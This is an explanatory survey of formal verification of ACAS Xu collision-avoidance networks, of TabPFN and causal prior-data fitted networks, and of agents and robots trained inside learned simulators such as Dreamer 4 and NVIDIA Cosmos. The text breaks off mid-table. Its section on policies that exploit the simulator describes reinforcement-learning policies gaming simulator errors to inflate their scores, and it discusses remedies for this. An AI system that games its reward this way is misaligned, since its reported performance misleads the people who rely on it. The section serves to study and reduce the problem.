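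Because the diagrams are exact, the researchers could also use them to check the Reluplex properties against the original tables. Four of the ten properties failed on at least one table. It is unclear whether engineers should correct the tables or the properties. The failures do not directly contradict the earlier proofs, because some of those proofs covered only one network and the diagrams cannot express a property about scores in its original form.

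### Does following the advice keep aircraft apart?

A proof about a single output does not show that a whole flight is safe, because a drone follows one advisory, reaches a new position and receives another. A series of turns that each look reasonable can still end in a collision. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tested this full cycle of advisories and movements. They assumed perfect sensors, a drone that obeys immediately and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. Working backwards from near collisions, they usually found a starting point that led to one in less than a minute.

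In one case, the drone was already moving out of the path of an aircraft behind it when the network turned it back. In another, the advice switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the near collision, probably because the angle to the intruder had passed from −180° to 180°. Both angles describe the same direction, but the network received them as very different numbers.

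Random simulation was much worse at finding such cases. With both aircraft at the same altitude, 1.5 million simulated encounters produced about 17 near collisions on average. In 150 million such encounters, every near collision involved a drone flying slower than 453 feet per second, whereas Bak and Tran's method found a failure at 882 feet per second. Bak and Tran could prove safety only for a version of the system that rounded its inputs, and only at restricted speeds, such as a drone flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The networks they tested came from an early prototype, so the failures do not show that the approved ACAS X tables are unsafe.

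Other networks have done better under specific assumptions. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, proved that networks inspired by ACAS X were safe within certain limits on how the aircraft could move. When they relaxed the limits, unsafe encounters became possible. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) describes a method that either proves a network safe or finds all its counterexamples. In one counterexample, a network issued an advisory to descend just after issuing one to climb.

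Another approach uses the laws of motion to work out when an advisory is safe, regardless of how the system chose it. Suppose two aircraft are level at the same altitude and one receives an advisory to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second. The ACAS X specification assumes that the pilot responds after five seconds and accelerates at no less than a quarter of gravity. At that minimum acceleration, gaining 100 feet takes about 10.5 seconds: 5 for the delay, 3.1 to reach the climb rate, which gains 39 feet, and 2.4 to climb the other 61 feet. If the aircraft will be within 500 feet horizontally before then, the advisory is not safe under these assumptions.

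Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2017), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, proved which geometric configurations are safe in this way. They compared their results with the advice ACAS X gives and found some conflicts.

The early proofs assumed that the intruder does not manoeuvre. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021) treats the encounter as a game in which the intruder can also change course, even in ways that increase the danger. It proves when the pilot can still avoid a collision, provided that the intruder's ability to accelerate is limited. No proof is possible without this limit, because a more agile aircraft could always force a collision. Checking the whole ACAS X system directly was infeasible because its main table would have produced at least half a trillion cases.

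Researchers are still extending these proofs. The original safety theorem relied on a test for safe advisories that refers to every future moment. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) shows how to carry the theorem over to an explicit version of the test, with a computer checking each step.

### Why a table works here, and how it grows

Collision avoidance suits this approach unusually well because a few variables describe an encounter, engineers know how aircraft move, and the system only has to look about a minute ahead. Regulators also have decades of radar data, and they continue to monitor the system in use through the messages that aircraft automatically broadcast whenever they receive an advisory.

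The number of variables is the hardest of these conditions to relax. Each ACAS Xu table divides distance into 41 values, two angles into 39 each, two speeds into 12 each, and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation into 10. This gives

41 × 39 × 39 × 12 × 12 × 10 = 89,799,840 states

One more variable with 40 values would increase the number of states to about 3.6 billion. A second intruder would add its own distance, two angles, speed and time, multiplying the number of states by about 7.5 million. At the current size per state, each 944-megabyte table would grow to about 7 million gigabytes.

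ACAS X avoids this by looking up the costs for each intruder separately and choosing the action whose worst cost is lowest. The table stays the same size, but the calculation leaves out how the encounters will develop together. The designers made a similar simplification for a single intruder in the version that advises pilots to climb or descend, where they reduced the horizontal motion to a countdown.

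Many decisions cannot be simplified so easily. If a patient were described by twenty facts, each with ten possible values, there would be 10²⁰ states. Doctors also know much less about how patients respond to treatment than engineers know about how aircraft climb. Deep reinforcement learning can avoid the table by training a network to choose actions directly, but Katz and colleagues warn that such methods are often brittle and need careful tuning to be safe.

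## TabPFN: a predictor trained only on data from simulated causal models

ACAS X relies on one detailed model of one situation. Most tables that people want predictions from, such as a hospital's patient records or a bank's past loans, come without such a model. A prior-data fitted network (PFN) is instead trained on simulated data from a huge number of randomly generated causal models, in the hope that some of them resemble whatever produced the real table. The best-known PFN is TabPFN, which researchers at the University of Freiburg and the company Prior Labs developed. It predicts one column of a table from the others, for example whether a borrower will default.

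### How the training works

*Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (2021) introduced the method. Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, describe the version of TabPFN that appeared in *Nature*. Its training repeats five steps:

1. A program draws a random causal model. It chooses a number of variables and connects them with arrows from causes to effects, without loops. Each arrow gets a random function, such as a small neural network, a decision tree or a rule that sorts numbers into categories.
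2. For each row of a table, the program feeds random numbers into the variables that have no causes and passes them along the arrows, adding noise on the way. It keeps some variables as input columns and one as the column to predict, and leaves out the rest.
3. The program makes the table messier by deleting values, distorting columns or rounding numbers into bins.
4. It hides the value to be predicted in some of the rows.
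5. A transformer receives the whole table, and training adjusts it to give more probability to the hidden values.

Each of the roughly 100 million simulated datasets has its own causal model, so memorising any one of them does not help. The network has to learn a general procedure for making predictions from a table. Training took two weeks on eight graphics cards. The trained network can then fill in the missing values in a user's real table in a single pass, without further training.

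### Why the network approximates Bayesian prediction

The training minimises

E[−log q(y | x, D)]

where D is the visible rows, x is the inputs of a hidden row, y is its hidden value and q is the probability the network gives to that value. E is the average over simulated causal models and the tables they produce. This is the same penalty as in next-token prediction, and only the source of the data has changed.

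A toy version with invented numbers shows what the penalty rewards. Suppose the program simulates two kinds of hospital equally often, one where 80% of patients recover and one where 40% do. The network receives a table of two patients who both recovered. An 80% hospital produces that table 64% of the time and a 40% hospital 16% of the time, so four in five such tables come from an 80% hospital. The next patient therefore recovers in

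0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 72%

of cases. As in next-token prediction, the penalty rewards matching this frequency, so the best answer is 72%. Bayes' rule gives the same answer. It starts from a prior, the probabilities before seeing the data (50% for each kind of hospital), and combines it with the data to give a posterior (80% and 20%).

The general argument has the same form. For a given table D and inputs x, let p be the true frequency of each value y among the simulated cases. The average penalty is then

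−Σ p log q = −Σ p log p + Σ p log(p / q)

The network cannot change the first sum on the right. The other sum, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is never negative and is zero only if q equals p. *ZEUS* (2025) uses this equivalence to explain PFNs. The frequency p is the posterior predictive distribution,

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, φ) p(φ | D) dφ

which averages the predictions of every causal model φ, weighted by its probability given the table. The network never calculates those weights, because the simulated examples already occur in the right proportions.

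A real network only approximates this ideal. *Universal priors* (2026) compared a transformer trained in a similar way with the exact Bayesian answer on problems where that answer can be calculated. The difference was small compared with the exact method's excess error. *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* reported that transformers closely approximated standard Bayesian models and ran orders of magnitude faster than conventional sampling.

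### Accuracy on real tables

Hollmann and colleagues tested TabPFN on 57 real datasets with up to 10,000 rows and 500 input columns. They compared it mainly with gradient-boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees and had dominated predictions from tables for 20 years. On the 29 datasets with categories to predict, they measured how well each method ranked the cases, then rescaled the scores so that the best method on each dataset got 1 and the worst got 0. TabPFN averaged 0.939 with its default settings, in 2.8 seconds. CatBoost, the strongest boosted-tree program, averaged 0.752 by default and 0.822 after four hours of tuning. AutoGluon, which combines many tuned models, averaged 0.914.

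The rescaling can make small differences look large where all the methods do about equally well. TabPFN's speed advantage applies only to fitting and predicting combined. With 10,000 rows already loaded, TabPFN took 0.2 seconds to predict one new case, while CatBoost took 0.0002 seconds.

Later versions handle much larger tables, according to Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026).

| Version | Date | Rows | Input columns | Adjustable numbers in the network |
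|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN v1 | 2022 | 1,000 | 100 | 26 million |
| TabPFN v2 (*Nature*) | January 2025 | 10,000 | 500 | 7 to 11 million |
| TabPFN-2.5 | November 2025 | 100,000 | 2,000 | 10 to 11 million |
| TabPFN-3 | May 2026 | 1,000,000 | 2,000 | 53 to 58 million |
| TabPFN-3.5 | September 2026 | 1,000,000 | 6,000 | 220 million |

By May 2026, such models had displaced boosted trees as the strongest predictors on standard small and medium-sized benchmarks, according to *TabPFN-3* (2026). Those benchmarks mostly draw the training and test rows from the same source. *Beyond IID* (2026), which had four authors who also worked on TabPFN, introduced harder tests, such as predicting for a hospital missing from the training data. Models of this kind available at the time did well with up to 100,000 rows but lost to tuned conventional methods on larger tables and on new groups. TabPFN-3.5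 now ranks first on this benchmark overall. Tuned conventional neural networks still do better on large tables, new groups and later time periods, though TabPFN-3.5 matches the best of them on tables with up to 100,000 rows.

Clinical comparisons have been less favourable. *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions* reports that older methods did as well as the foundation models. In *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026), the boosted-tree program XGBoost outscored TabPFN-3 on two large collections of intensive-care records, by 0.819 to 0.792 on one and 0.792 to 0.759 on the other. TabPFN-3 scored higher on small diabetes and heart-disease datasets, but by less than the variation between runs.

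### From predicting records to estimating effects

TabPFN's training data come from causal models, but the network only learns to predict recorded values. If a hospital's table left out severity, its predictions would wrongly favour withholding the drug, as would those of any other good predictor of the records. Two groups changed what the network predicts.

*Do-PFN* (Robertson, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) simulates an intervention in each causal model. The program first generates ordinary records. It then deletes the arrows leading into the treatment, sets the treatment to 0 or 1 and calculates the outcome. The network receives the ordinary records, along with a new case's pre-treatment characteristics and assigned treatment, and learns to predict the outcome under that intervention. The simulator can supply these outcomes, which real records lack, because the causal model specifies every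 arrow.

Robertson and colleagues tested whether this change mattered by training a second network, Dont-PFN, on the same causal models to predict ordinary outcomes. Do-PFN predicted the results of interventions significantly better than Dont-PFN across six causal structures, and about as well as methods that were given the true causal diagram. These tests relied on simulated data. Even for the two real datasets, on smartphone sales and law school grades, outcomes had to be simulated so that there was a correct answer to compare against.

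In *CausalPFN*, Balazadeh, Kamkari and colleagues (2025) restrict the simulated worlds to those where the table includes every confounder, meaning every variable that influences both the treatment and the outcome. They start from a real or synthetic table and use some columns as characteristics and two others as the average outcomes with and without treatment. They then assign treatment using a random function of the characteristics and hide the outcome of the option not taken. CausalPFN therefore learns partly from 337 real tables, although the treatments in them are invented.

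On 310 benchmark tasks, CausalPFN had the best average rank for estimating how effects vary between people, 2.3 compared with 3.6 for the best standard estimator. For estimating the average effect over everyone, two standard estimators ranked slightly better. The mix of tasks helped CausalPFN because 200 of the 310 came from one job-training study, on which it did well, and only 10 came from the ACIC 2016 benchmark, on which five standard estimators beat it.

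### Outside tests of the causal versions

In *Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Causal Inference*, Mourao, Hajage and colleagues (2026) tested CausalPFN on simulated patients modelled on two real medical datasets. The tables included every confounder, as CausalPFN assumes. In one scenario, the true effect of a pancreatic duct procedure on the risk of pancreatitis was 6.2 percentage points. A 95% interval should contain the true effect in 95% of simulated samples.

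| Patients in sample | CausalPFN's average error (points) | Average width of its 95% interval (points) | Intervals containing the truth: CausalPFN | Intervals containing the truth: logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 3.0 | 14.2 | 76% | 95% |
| 500 | 3.1 | 9.1 | 67% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 3.1 | 6.5 | 54% | 95% |

More data made CausalPFN's intervals narrower but did not reduce its average error, so the intervals missed the truth more often. Comparing treated and untreated patients without adjustment gave an error of 6.0 points, so CausalPFN removed only about half of the confounding. In the other scenario, on chemotherapy for breast cancer, its intervals contained the truth 68% of the time with 1,000 patients. Standard methods could fail there too. Intervals from logistic regression contained the truth 95% of the time when Mourao and colleagues used it to predict outcomes, but only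 75% when they used it to reweight the patients.

*Frequentist Consistency of Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Causal Inference* (2026) offers a possible explanation. If confounding is weak in most of the simulated datasets, training in effect builds in the assumption that treated and untreated people are already comparable. Real data may overturn that assumption very slowly or not at all. *Debiased Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Amortized Bayesian Semi-Parametric Inference* (2026) adds that earlier causal PFNs had at best a proof that their estimates approach the truth as data accumulate. That proof does not show how far off an estimate is likely to be with a given amount of data.

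An alternative is to use TabPFN only for prediction and estimate the causal effect with an explicit statistical procedure. One such procedure, the DR-Learner, predicts each person's outcome with and without treatment, then corrects the difference using the estimated probability that the person would be treated. *What You Observe Determines How You Identify Causal Effects* (Jung, Seo and colleagues, 2026) compares this approach with CausalPFN, Do-PFN and a third causal PFN, CausalFM. The table shows the average squared error in the estimated effects. It also includes CFRNet, a neural network trained separately on each dataset, and the X-Learner, another explicit procedure.

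| Method | ACIC 2016 | Job training, PSID comparison group (millions) | Job training, CPS comparison group (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CausalPFN | 3.2 | 44 | 11 |
| Do-PFN | 31.5 | 373 | 81 |
| CausalFM | 23.6 | 423 | 86 |
| CFRNet | 11.4 | 18 | 19 |
| TabPFN-3.5 with DR-Learner | 1.2 | 43 | 15 |
| TabPFN-3.5 with X-Learner | 1.1 | 456 | 145 |

No method was best throughout, and the same predictor ranged from best to worst of these six depending on the procedure it was used in. Users therefore still have to choose a procedure, which causal PFNs were meant to make unnecessary.

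Jung and colleagues also changed simulated worlds in ways whose consequences they knew. When they reversed the confounding but kept the treatment effect the same, CausalPFN's estimates changed but should not have. When they doubled the effect, Do-PFN's estimates did not change to match. TabPFN-3.5 with an explicit procedure generally did better on both tests.

The researchers also tested each method on real data from three randomised trials, by estimating the treatment's effect on something measured before the treatment began, such as earlier earnings, where the correct answer is zero. TabPFN-3.5 came closest in two trials when it used a single model for treated and untreated people, and CausalFM came closest in the third. This test favours methods that give estimates near zero, since always estimating zero would earn a perfect score. Mourao and colleagues note that single-model methods tend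 to shrink estimates towards zero, and TabPFN used in this way had large errors in their simulations, where the treatment did have an effect.

### When the data fit more than one causal model

In most of these tests, the effect was identifiable, meaning that the data and the stated assumptions were enough to determine it. *Causal Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the outcomes in the job-training benchmarks depend only on recorded variables, which rules out hidden confounders by construction. Real data may have hidden confounders.

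Suppose two causal models, M₁ and M₂, are equally likely to produce a table D. By Bayes' rule,

p(M₁ | D) / p(M₂ | D) = [p(D | M₁) / p(D | M₂)] × [p(M₁) / p(M₂)]

The first ratio on the right is 1 no matter how many rows the table has, so the odds stay where the simulator's designers set them. In the drug example, the same numbers meant a gain of 10 points if the second variable came before treatment and a loss of 14 if it came afterwards. If a simulator produced both structures equally often, the average estimate would be a loss of 2 points. If it produced the "before" structure four times as often, the average would be a gain of 5.2 points, and the recommendation would change because of a setting in the simulator.

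Balazadeh and colleagues prove that estimates such as CausalPFN's converge to the truth with enough data, for almost every world in the prior, if and only if the effects in those worlds are identifiable. They therefore exclude hidden confounders from the simulator. The network is never trained on tables that hidden confounders make misleading, so its output can't warn a user who gives it one. Do-PFN's simulator does include hidden confounders. In the test where one made the effect impossible to determine, Do-PFN's predictions were suitably spread out and its intervals were calibrated, though the average prediction alone doesn't show this uncertainty.

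CausalPFN gives intervals with its estimates, and Do-PFN gives a full distribution. *Temporal Causal Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Panel Data with Learned Reliability Signals* (2026) therefore goes too far in criticising all earlier causal PFNs for giving a single estimate with no indication of whether to trust it. The criticism does hold for CausalPFN when a confounder is missing.

Another option is to report every effect that the data allow. Balazadeh and colleagues use the example of an online retailer deciding whether to offer a customer a discount. Suppose half of past customers received a discount and 30% of them bought something, compared with 20% of the others. Nobody knows what the customers who received the discount would have done without it, or what the others would have done with it. If everyone received the discount, between 15% and 65% would buy, and if nobody did, between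 10% and 60% would. The discount could therefore change the share of customers who buy by anything from −45 to +55 percentage points. This range is too wide to settle the decision, and narrowing it takes assumptions or an experiment. Jung and colleagues found that methods based on TabPFN-3.5 estimated the ends of ranges like this more accurately than the alternatives they tried.

### When the simulator leaves out the real mechanism

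Even an identifiable effect can be estimated wrongly if nothing in the simulator resembles the real process. In the toy example, every simulated hospital had a recovery rate of 80% or 40%. If the real rate is 60% and 600 of the 1,000 patients in the table recovered, exact Bayesian prediction would favour the 40% hospital by more than ten billion to one and predict a 40% chance of recovery for the next patient. TabPFN's simulator is far more varied, so it should avoid an error this crude, but its probabilities are also calibrated only on average over the worlds it simulates.

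Balazadeh and colleagues tested this by training versions of CausalPFN on one family of mathematical functions, either waves or polynomials, and evaluating them on the other. The intervals were reliable on the family used in training but severely overconfident on the other. Their remedy flattens the predicted distribution until its intervals contain enough of the recorded outcomes, and it removed the overconfidence in these tests. It assumes that intervals for recorded outcomes are at least as overconfident as intervals for effects, a pattern they observed in experiments. It also cannot reveal a hidden confounder, because a model can fit every recorded outcome and still be wrong about what would happen under the other treatment.

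Robertson and colleagues acknowledge that Do-PFN depends on how well its simulated causal models capture real ones, and that most of their evidence is synthetic. Developers of ordinary TabPFN can correct the simulator when it falls short on real tables. For version 3.5, Prior Labs changed the simulator to produce more tables with new groups, many columns and columns with many categories. Developers of causal versions get much less feedback from real data, because real records show only one outcome per person.

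A PFN's assumptions are also harder for outsiders to inspect than a single causal diagram, because the assumptions lie in the code that generates millions of diagrams and in how often it generates each kind.

### Beyond ordinary tables

The same method works for other kinds of data if a program can generate realistic examples. TabPFN-3.5 forecasts time series better than an earlier TabPFN built for forecasting, and an extension handles databases of linked tables. *MapPFN* (2026) applies the method to predicting how cells respond when researchers alter their genes. *Transformers Can Learn Posterior Predictive Distributions In-Context* (2026) cites versions for RNA folding and genomic prediction.

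Language is harder, because nobody has a simulator that generates realistic documents from known causes. When benchmark tables include text or images, the basic TabPFN-3.5 relies on other methods, including separately trained networks, to turn them into numbers first. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's proposed Scientist AI is also meant to produce posterior probabilities, but for statements in ordinary language.

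Do-PFN and CausalPFN also estimate the effect of a single yes-or-no choice. Driving a car or controlling a robot takes a long series of choices, and each one changes the situation for the next.

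## Agents trained inside learned simulators: Minecraft, robots and cars

Letting a robot or a self-driving car practise in the real world is slow, expensive and sometimes dangerous. Engineers could write aircraft simulators by hand, but a cable bending in a gripper or a busy street seen from a moving car is much harder to describe in equations. Researchers therefore train a network on recordings to predict the result of each action, and let a policy practise inside that network. Some of the most detailed evidence on how well this works comes from Minecraft, a video game in which players gather materials from a world of blocks and turn them into tools.

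### Finding diamonds without playing the game

*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) presents Dreamer 4, an agent that found diamonds in Minecraft after learning only from recordings. To mine a diamond, a player needs an iron pickaxe, which requires wood, stone, a furnace and iron. Experienced players take about 20 minutes, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. Dreamer 4 learned from 2,541 hours of recordings of paid players, which included the screen, the players' actions and a log of events such as crafting a tool. The earlier agent in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) also found diamonds, but it learned by playing the game.

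Dreamer 4's tokenizer compresses each video frame from about 740,000 numbers to 8,192. It learns by reconstructing frames in which up to 90% of the image is hidden. The compressed frame can be turned back into a picture, whereas Yann LeCun's joint-embedding architecture predicts abstract representations without reconstructing images.

A second network, the dynamics network, predicts the next compressed frame from the earlier frames and the player's actions. During training, the researchers mix the true next frame z with random noise ε:

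z̃ = (1 − τ)ε + τz

Here τ is a number between 0 (pure noise) and 1 (the true frame). The network receives the mixture and estimates z, and the basic penalty is the squared distance between its estimate and z. To generate a new frame, the network starts from pure noise and removes the noise in four passes. Different starting noise can lead to different futures, so the network does not have to produce a blurred average of them. It generates 21 frames per second on one graphics chip, slightly faster than the game runs.

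The policy begins by imitating the recorded players, while another part of the network learns to predict rewards for completing tasks such as crafting a stone pickaxe. Reinforcement learning then improves the policy without running the game. Starting from a stretch of recorded play, the policy repeatedly chooses an action and the dynamics network generates the next frame, producing an imagined sequence of play called a rollout. The reward predictor scores each step, and a value function estimates the rewards that would come after the rollout ends. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.997, so a reward 20 seconds away counts for about 30% of an immediate one. Training makes an action more likely if the result was at least as good as the value estimate, and less likely if it was worse. A penalty keeps the policy close to what the human players did.

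The researchers also tried to keep the simulator from predicting success too often. They hid the current task from the dynamics network, because a network given the task of getting iron might predict that iron would appear whatever the player did. They also didn't train its predictions on clips selected for success, which would have made it overestimate how often attempts succeed. The records in the hospital example posed a similar problem, because they reflected the doctors' choices as well as the drug's effects.

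Hafner and colleagues tested each agent in 1,000 hour-long games in new worlds. The table shows the percentage of games in which each agent obtained an item.

| Agent | Stone pickaxe | Iron ore | Iron pickaxe | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VPT, OpenAI's earlier agent | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Imitation, trained from scratch | 53.8 | 26.5 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Imitation, starting from the vision-language model Gemma 3 | 76.7 | 46.3 | 11.2 | 0.0 |
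| Imitation, starting from Dreamer 4's world model | 89.4 | 62.9 | 16.9 | 0.0 |
| Dreamer 4 with imagined practice | 90.1 | 66.7 | 29.0 | 0.7 |

VPT had learned from 270,000 hours of YouTube videos, about 100 times as much footage as Dreamer 4. The table also shows two separate benefits of the world model. Learning to predict video gave the policy a better starting point, which raised the success rate for iron pickaxes from 0.6% to 16.9%. Practising in imagination then raised it to 29.0%. Only the agent that practised in imagination found any diamonds, and in just seven of its 1,000 games.

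The researchers also supplied much of the plan. During the test, they gave Dreamer 4 a fixed sequence of 25 instructions, from mining ten logs to mining diamonds. The agent had learned how to carry out each step.

The researchers tested the simulator separately by having a person play inside it. The player completed 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat, compared with five in the large version of an earlier simulator called Oasis. In Oasis, large structures appeared after the player had placed a few blocks, probably because people in the recordings who placed a few blocks usually went on to place more. If so, Oasis was predicting what usually came next in the recordings instead of what the player's own action would do.

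Most recordings of the real world have no labels for the actions taken in them. When Hafner and colleagues removed the action labels from all but 100 hours of the Minecraft videos, the simulator kept 85% of the benefit of the labels on one measure of image accuracy and all of it on another. This suggests that a network could learn how the world looks and moves from ordinary video, and then learn the effects of a robot's actions from a much smaller set of labelled recordings.

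### How small errors compound

If a simulator makes each step correctly with probability 0.99, and errors are independent, the chance of 100 steps without an error is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

An agent that gets each action right 99.9% of the time has about a 90% chance of completing 100 actions without an error. To have an even chance of completing the 24,000 actions of a Minecraft diamond hunt without one, it would have to get each action right about 99.997% of the time.

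This calculation is too pessimistic in that many errors do not matter. For example, a cloud of the wrong shape does not affect a policy trained to find iron. But the calculation is also too optimistic, because it treats errors as independent when they are not. In ordinary training, the network predicts each frame from correct, recorded frames, but in use it predicts from frames it has generated itself. A small flaw in those frames puts it in a situation that was not in its training data, where it is more likely to make another error.

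Dreamer 4 reduces this problem by training the network on noisy past frames and adding a little noise to past frames when the model is used, so that the network relies less on their exact details. The network also predicts the clean frame, whereas many video generators predict the direction from noise to frame. The complete system scored 57 when predicting clean frames and 124 when predicting directions, on a measure of how much generated videos differ from real ones (lower is better).

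Another remedy is to train the network on its own output. *Interactive World Simulation with Cosmos for Physical AI* (2026) describes how NVIDIA turned its Cosmos 3 video models into simulators this way. In a test on 30 robot recordings, an early version that generated whole clips at once scored 13.5 decibels for agreement with the recorded pixels. The score fell to 11.8 after NVIDIA converted the model to generate video piece by piece, and then to do so in fewer passes. It returned to 13.5 after a final stage in which the model learned to continue from its own frames. That stage also changed the resolution of the training clips and other settings, so the improvement may not come entirely from training on its own output.

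Memory remains a problem for these methods. Dreamer 4 can use only the last 9.6 seconds of video, so something that has been out of view for longer may look different when the player turns back. Its inventory display also sometimes changes by itself. Imagined practice can tolerate these errors better than a complete imagined game could, because each rollout starts from a real recording.

### Policies that exploit the simulator

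Reinforcement learning favors actions that score well in the simulator, even when they do so only because of an error in the simulator. This is called model exploitation. Ha and Schmidhuber's fireball game from 2018 is still one of the clearest examples. In an imitation of the game with almost no randomness, the controller found a way of moving that stopped the monsters from firing. It survived for an average of 2,086 time steps there but only 193 in the real game, where random play lasted about 210.

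Searching through more plans can make this worse. Suppose 100 plans are equally good, but the simulator misjudges the score of each by a random amount with a standard deviation of 10 points. The plan with the highest simulated score will look about 25 points better than it is. With 10,000 plans, the gap grows to about 39 points. Reinforcement learning can try millions of variations, and it keeps moving towards the errors that raise the simulated score most.

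Ha and Schmidhuber addressed this by making the imitation more random, so that the controller could not use tricks that depended on one exact sequence of events. At the setting that proved successful, the controller survived for about 1,100 steps in the real game but only 918 in the imitation. With even more randomness, the imitation became too difficult and performance in the real game fell.

A more targeted method is to train several networks, called an ensemble, on the same recordings. They tend to agree about situations that are common in the recordings and disagree about unfamiliar ones. The policy then maximises a reduced reward,

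r̃ = r − λu

where r is the average predicted reward, u is the disagreement between the networks and λ sets how cautious the policy should be. Suppose three networks predict rewards of 9, 10 and 11 for one action, and 2, 10 and 18 for another. Both average 10, but the standard deviations are 1 and 8. With λ = 1, the policy would prefer the first action by 9 to 2. The method fails if all the networks make the same mistake, which can happen because they learned from the same data.

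Shorter rollouts make a policy less likely to encounter the simulator's errors. If the simulator is 99% accurate at each step, a ten-step rollout is free of errors about 90% of the time. However, the policy then depends more on an estimate of the value of everything after the rollout ends, and that estimate can also be wrong.

The most direct remedy is to let the policy act in the real environment and retrain the simulator on recordings of what happens. If the policy has learned a trick that works only in simulation, the new recordings will show it failing. This requires letting the policy fail, which may be acceptable in a game but not on a motorway. Developers who train language agents in simulated text environments must also decide whether to allow real failures in order to correct the simulator.

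Dreamer 4 relies on starting from real recordings and on the penalty for departing from human play, without using an ensemble or new real data. The policy improved in the real game, so exploitation of the simulator's errors cannot have cancelled out the benefit of imagined practice. But the comparisons do not show how much the penalty contributed, and it probably limits how far the agent can improve on its human examples. Hafner and colleagues suggest adding small amounts of corrective real data in future.

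### From simulated to real robots

A robot policy can perform well in simulation and fail on real hardware because friction, lighting or the weight of an object differs from what it practised with. This is called the sim-to-real gap. Engineers often respond with domain randomisation, varying these properties from one practice run to the next. A policy that learns to handle a wide enough range may then handle the real world as one more variation. But engineers still have to choose what to vary, and a policy that has practised with many levels of friction may fail on hardware where a cable stretches.

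Simulators now model more of these physical details. Robots have long learned to walk in simulation, and *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026) reports that researchers now use simulation for delicate work such as aligning gears and connecting cables. NVIDIA's Isaac Lab 3.0 runs thousands of simulated robots at once, and its physics engine can model cables, cloth and a strawberry that deforms in a robot's grip.

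Generated scenes can add variety to such simulators. Horizon Robotics' *Scaling Sim-to-Real Reinforcement Learning* describes fine-tuning a robot policy with reinforcement learning and domain randomisation in 100 generated 3D scenes. The policy's success rate on the real robot rose from 21.7% to 75%. Training in more scenes also improved results in scenes the policy had not been trained in.

The research institute Ai2 trained robot models entirely in simulation and transferred them to real robots without collecting further data. NVIDIA reports that adding large amounts of simulated data to a small set of real demonstrations raised success rates by an average of 38%. Its GR00T 2 model, which learned from recordings of robots and people, averaged 71% across 50 tasks with one demonstration of each task and 95% with five, according to Docca. These figures come from different robots and tasks,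 so they can't be used to judge whether simulated or real data is better, but they suggest that even a few real demonstrations are valuable.

World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) describes building a simulation from recordings of a real robot, its surroundings, the objects and demonstrations of the task. To check the simulation, the company runs the same sequence of actions in it and on the real robot and compares how the objects move. The company then varies the simulation's lighting, clutter, physics and camera position, and trains a policy on the variations. Policies trained this way routed a power cord around a refrigerator, plugged in cables, moved test tubes and picked single pencils out of a pile. In five such tasks, the robot worked for an hour without human help.

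These policies practiced only in simulation, but the simulator was built from recordings of the real task, including demonstrations. World Labs' description of them as trained with no real-world data therefore applies only to the practice itself. Using real data to build the simulator instead of to train each policy can still be worthwhile, because many policies and robots can use the same simulator.

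World Labs also tested whether simulated scores predict real ones. In a task where a robot passes a cube from one hand to the other, the company tested each version of a policy in 2,000 simulated trials and 100 real ones. Half used cube positions similar to those in training and half used new positions. It found that versions that did better in simulation also did better on the robot, and that failures occurred in similar places in both. This supports using simulation to discard weak versions. It is weaker support for choosing between versions with similar scores, because with 50 real trials for each set of positions and a success rate of 80%, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points.

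The video company Runway offers similar evidence for a simulator that generates the whole scene as video. Runway's *Accelerating Robot Policy Evaluation* shows a policy putting a cube in a bowl and failing to move a bottle in both the generated video and the real trials. These examples show that the simulator can match real outcomes, but a buyer would also need to know its error rate.

### What NVIDIA's simulators gain and lose with speed

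A policy's next action depends on the result of its last one, so a simulator used for training has to be fast. *Cosmos 3* (2026) presents NVIDIA's general video models, which can already generate training data, and describes generating complete training environments as a long-term aim. The standard model took 217 seconds to produce a 600-frame video, in blocks that took about 43 seconds each. The faster version in *Interactive World Simulation with Cosmos for Physical AI* returned four frames in 0.4 seconds.

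NVIDIA built three such simulators. One predicts what a robot's cameras will see after an action. Another, called Transfer, works alongside a conventional physics simulator. The physics simulator calculates how objects move, and a neural network turns the result into realistic images, so a mistake by the network can change how an apple looks but not whether the simulated hand drops it. The third works like Transfer, but for cars with several cameras.

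The company measured what it lost by making Transfer faster. The table shows how closely the generated videos followed the supplied outlines and depths at each stage of training.

| Version | Passes per prediction | Agreement with outlines (higher is better) | Depth error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generates the whole clip at once | 50 | 0.469 | 0.528 |
| Generates piece by piece | 50 | 0.297 | 0.759 |
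| Piece by piece, in fewer passes | 4 | 0.305 | 0.727 |
| Also trained on its own output | 4 | 0.341 | 0.619 |

Most of the loss came from generating the video piece by piece, which prevents the network from using later frames to work out earlier ones. Reducing the number of passes from 50 to four worsened these two measures only slightly, although video quality drifted more from start to end. Training the network on its own output recovered part of the loss, but the slow version remained better on all nine measures that NVIDIA reported.

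NVIDIA also tested Transfer with a policy controlling a simulated humanoid robot, which had to pick up an apple and put it on a plate. The policy worked from either images generated by Transfer or ordinary computer graphics. It had learned from 402 demonstrations on a real robot. The researchers tested six versions of the policy, saved at different points in training, from the same 32 starting positions.

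| Training steps | Successes with ordinary graphics | Successes with Transfer |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 17 | 20 |
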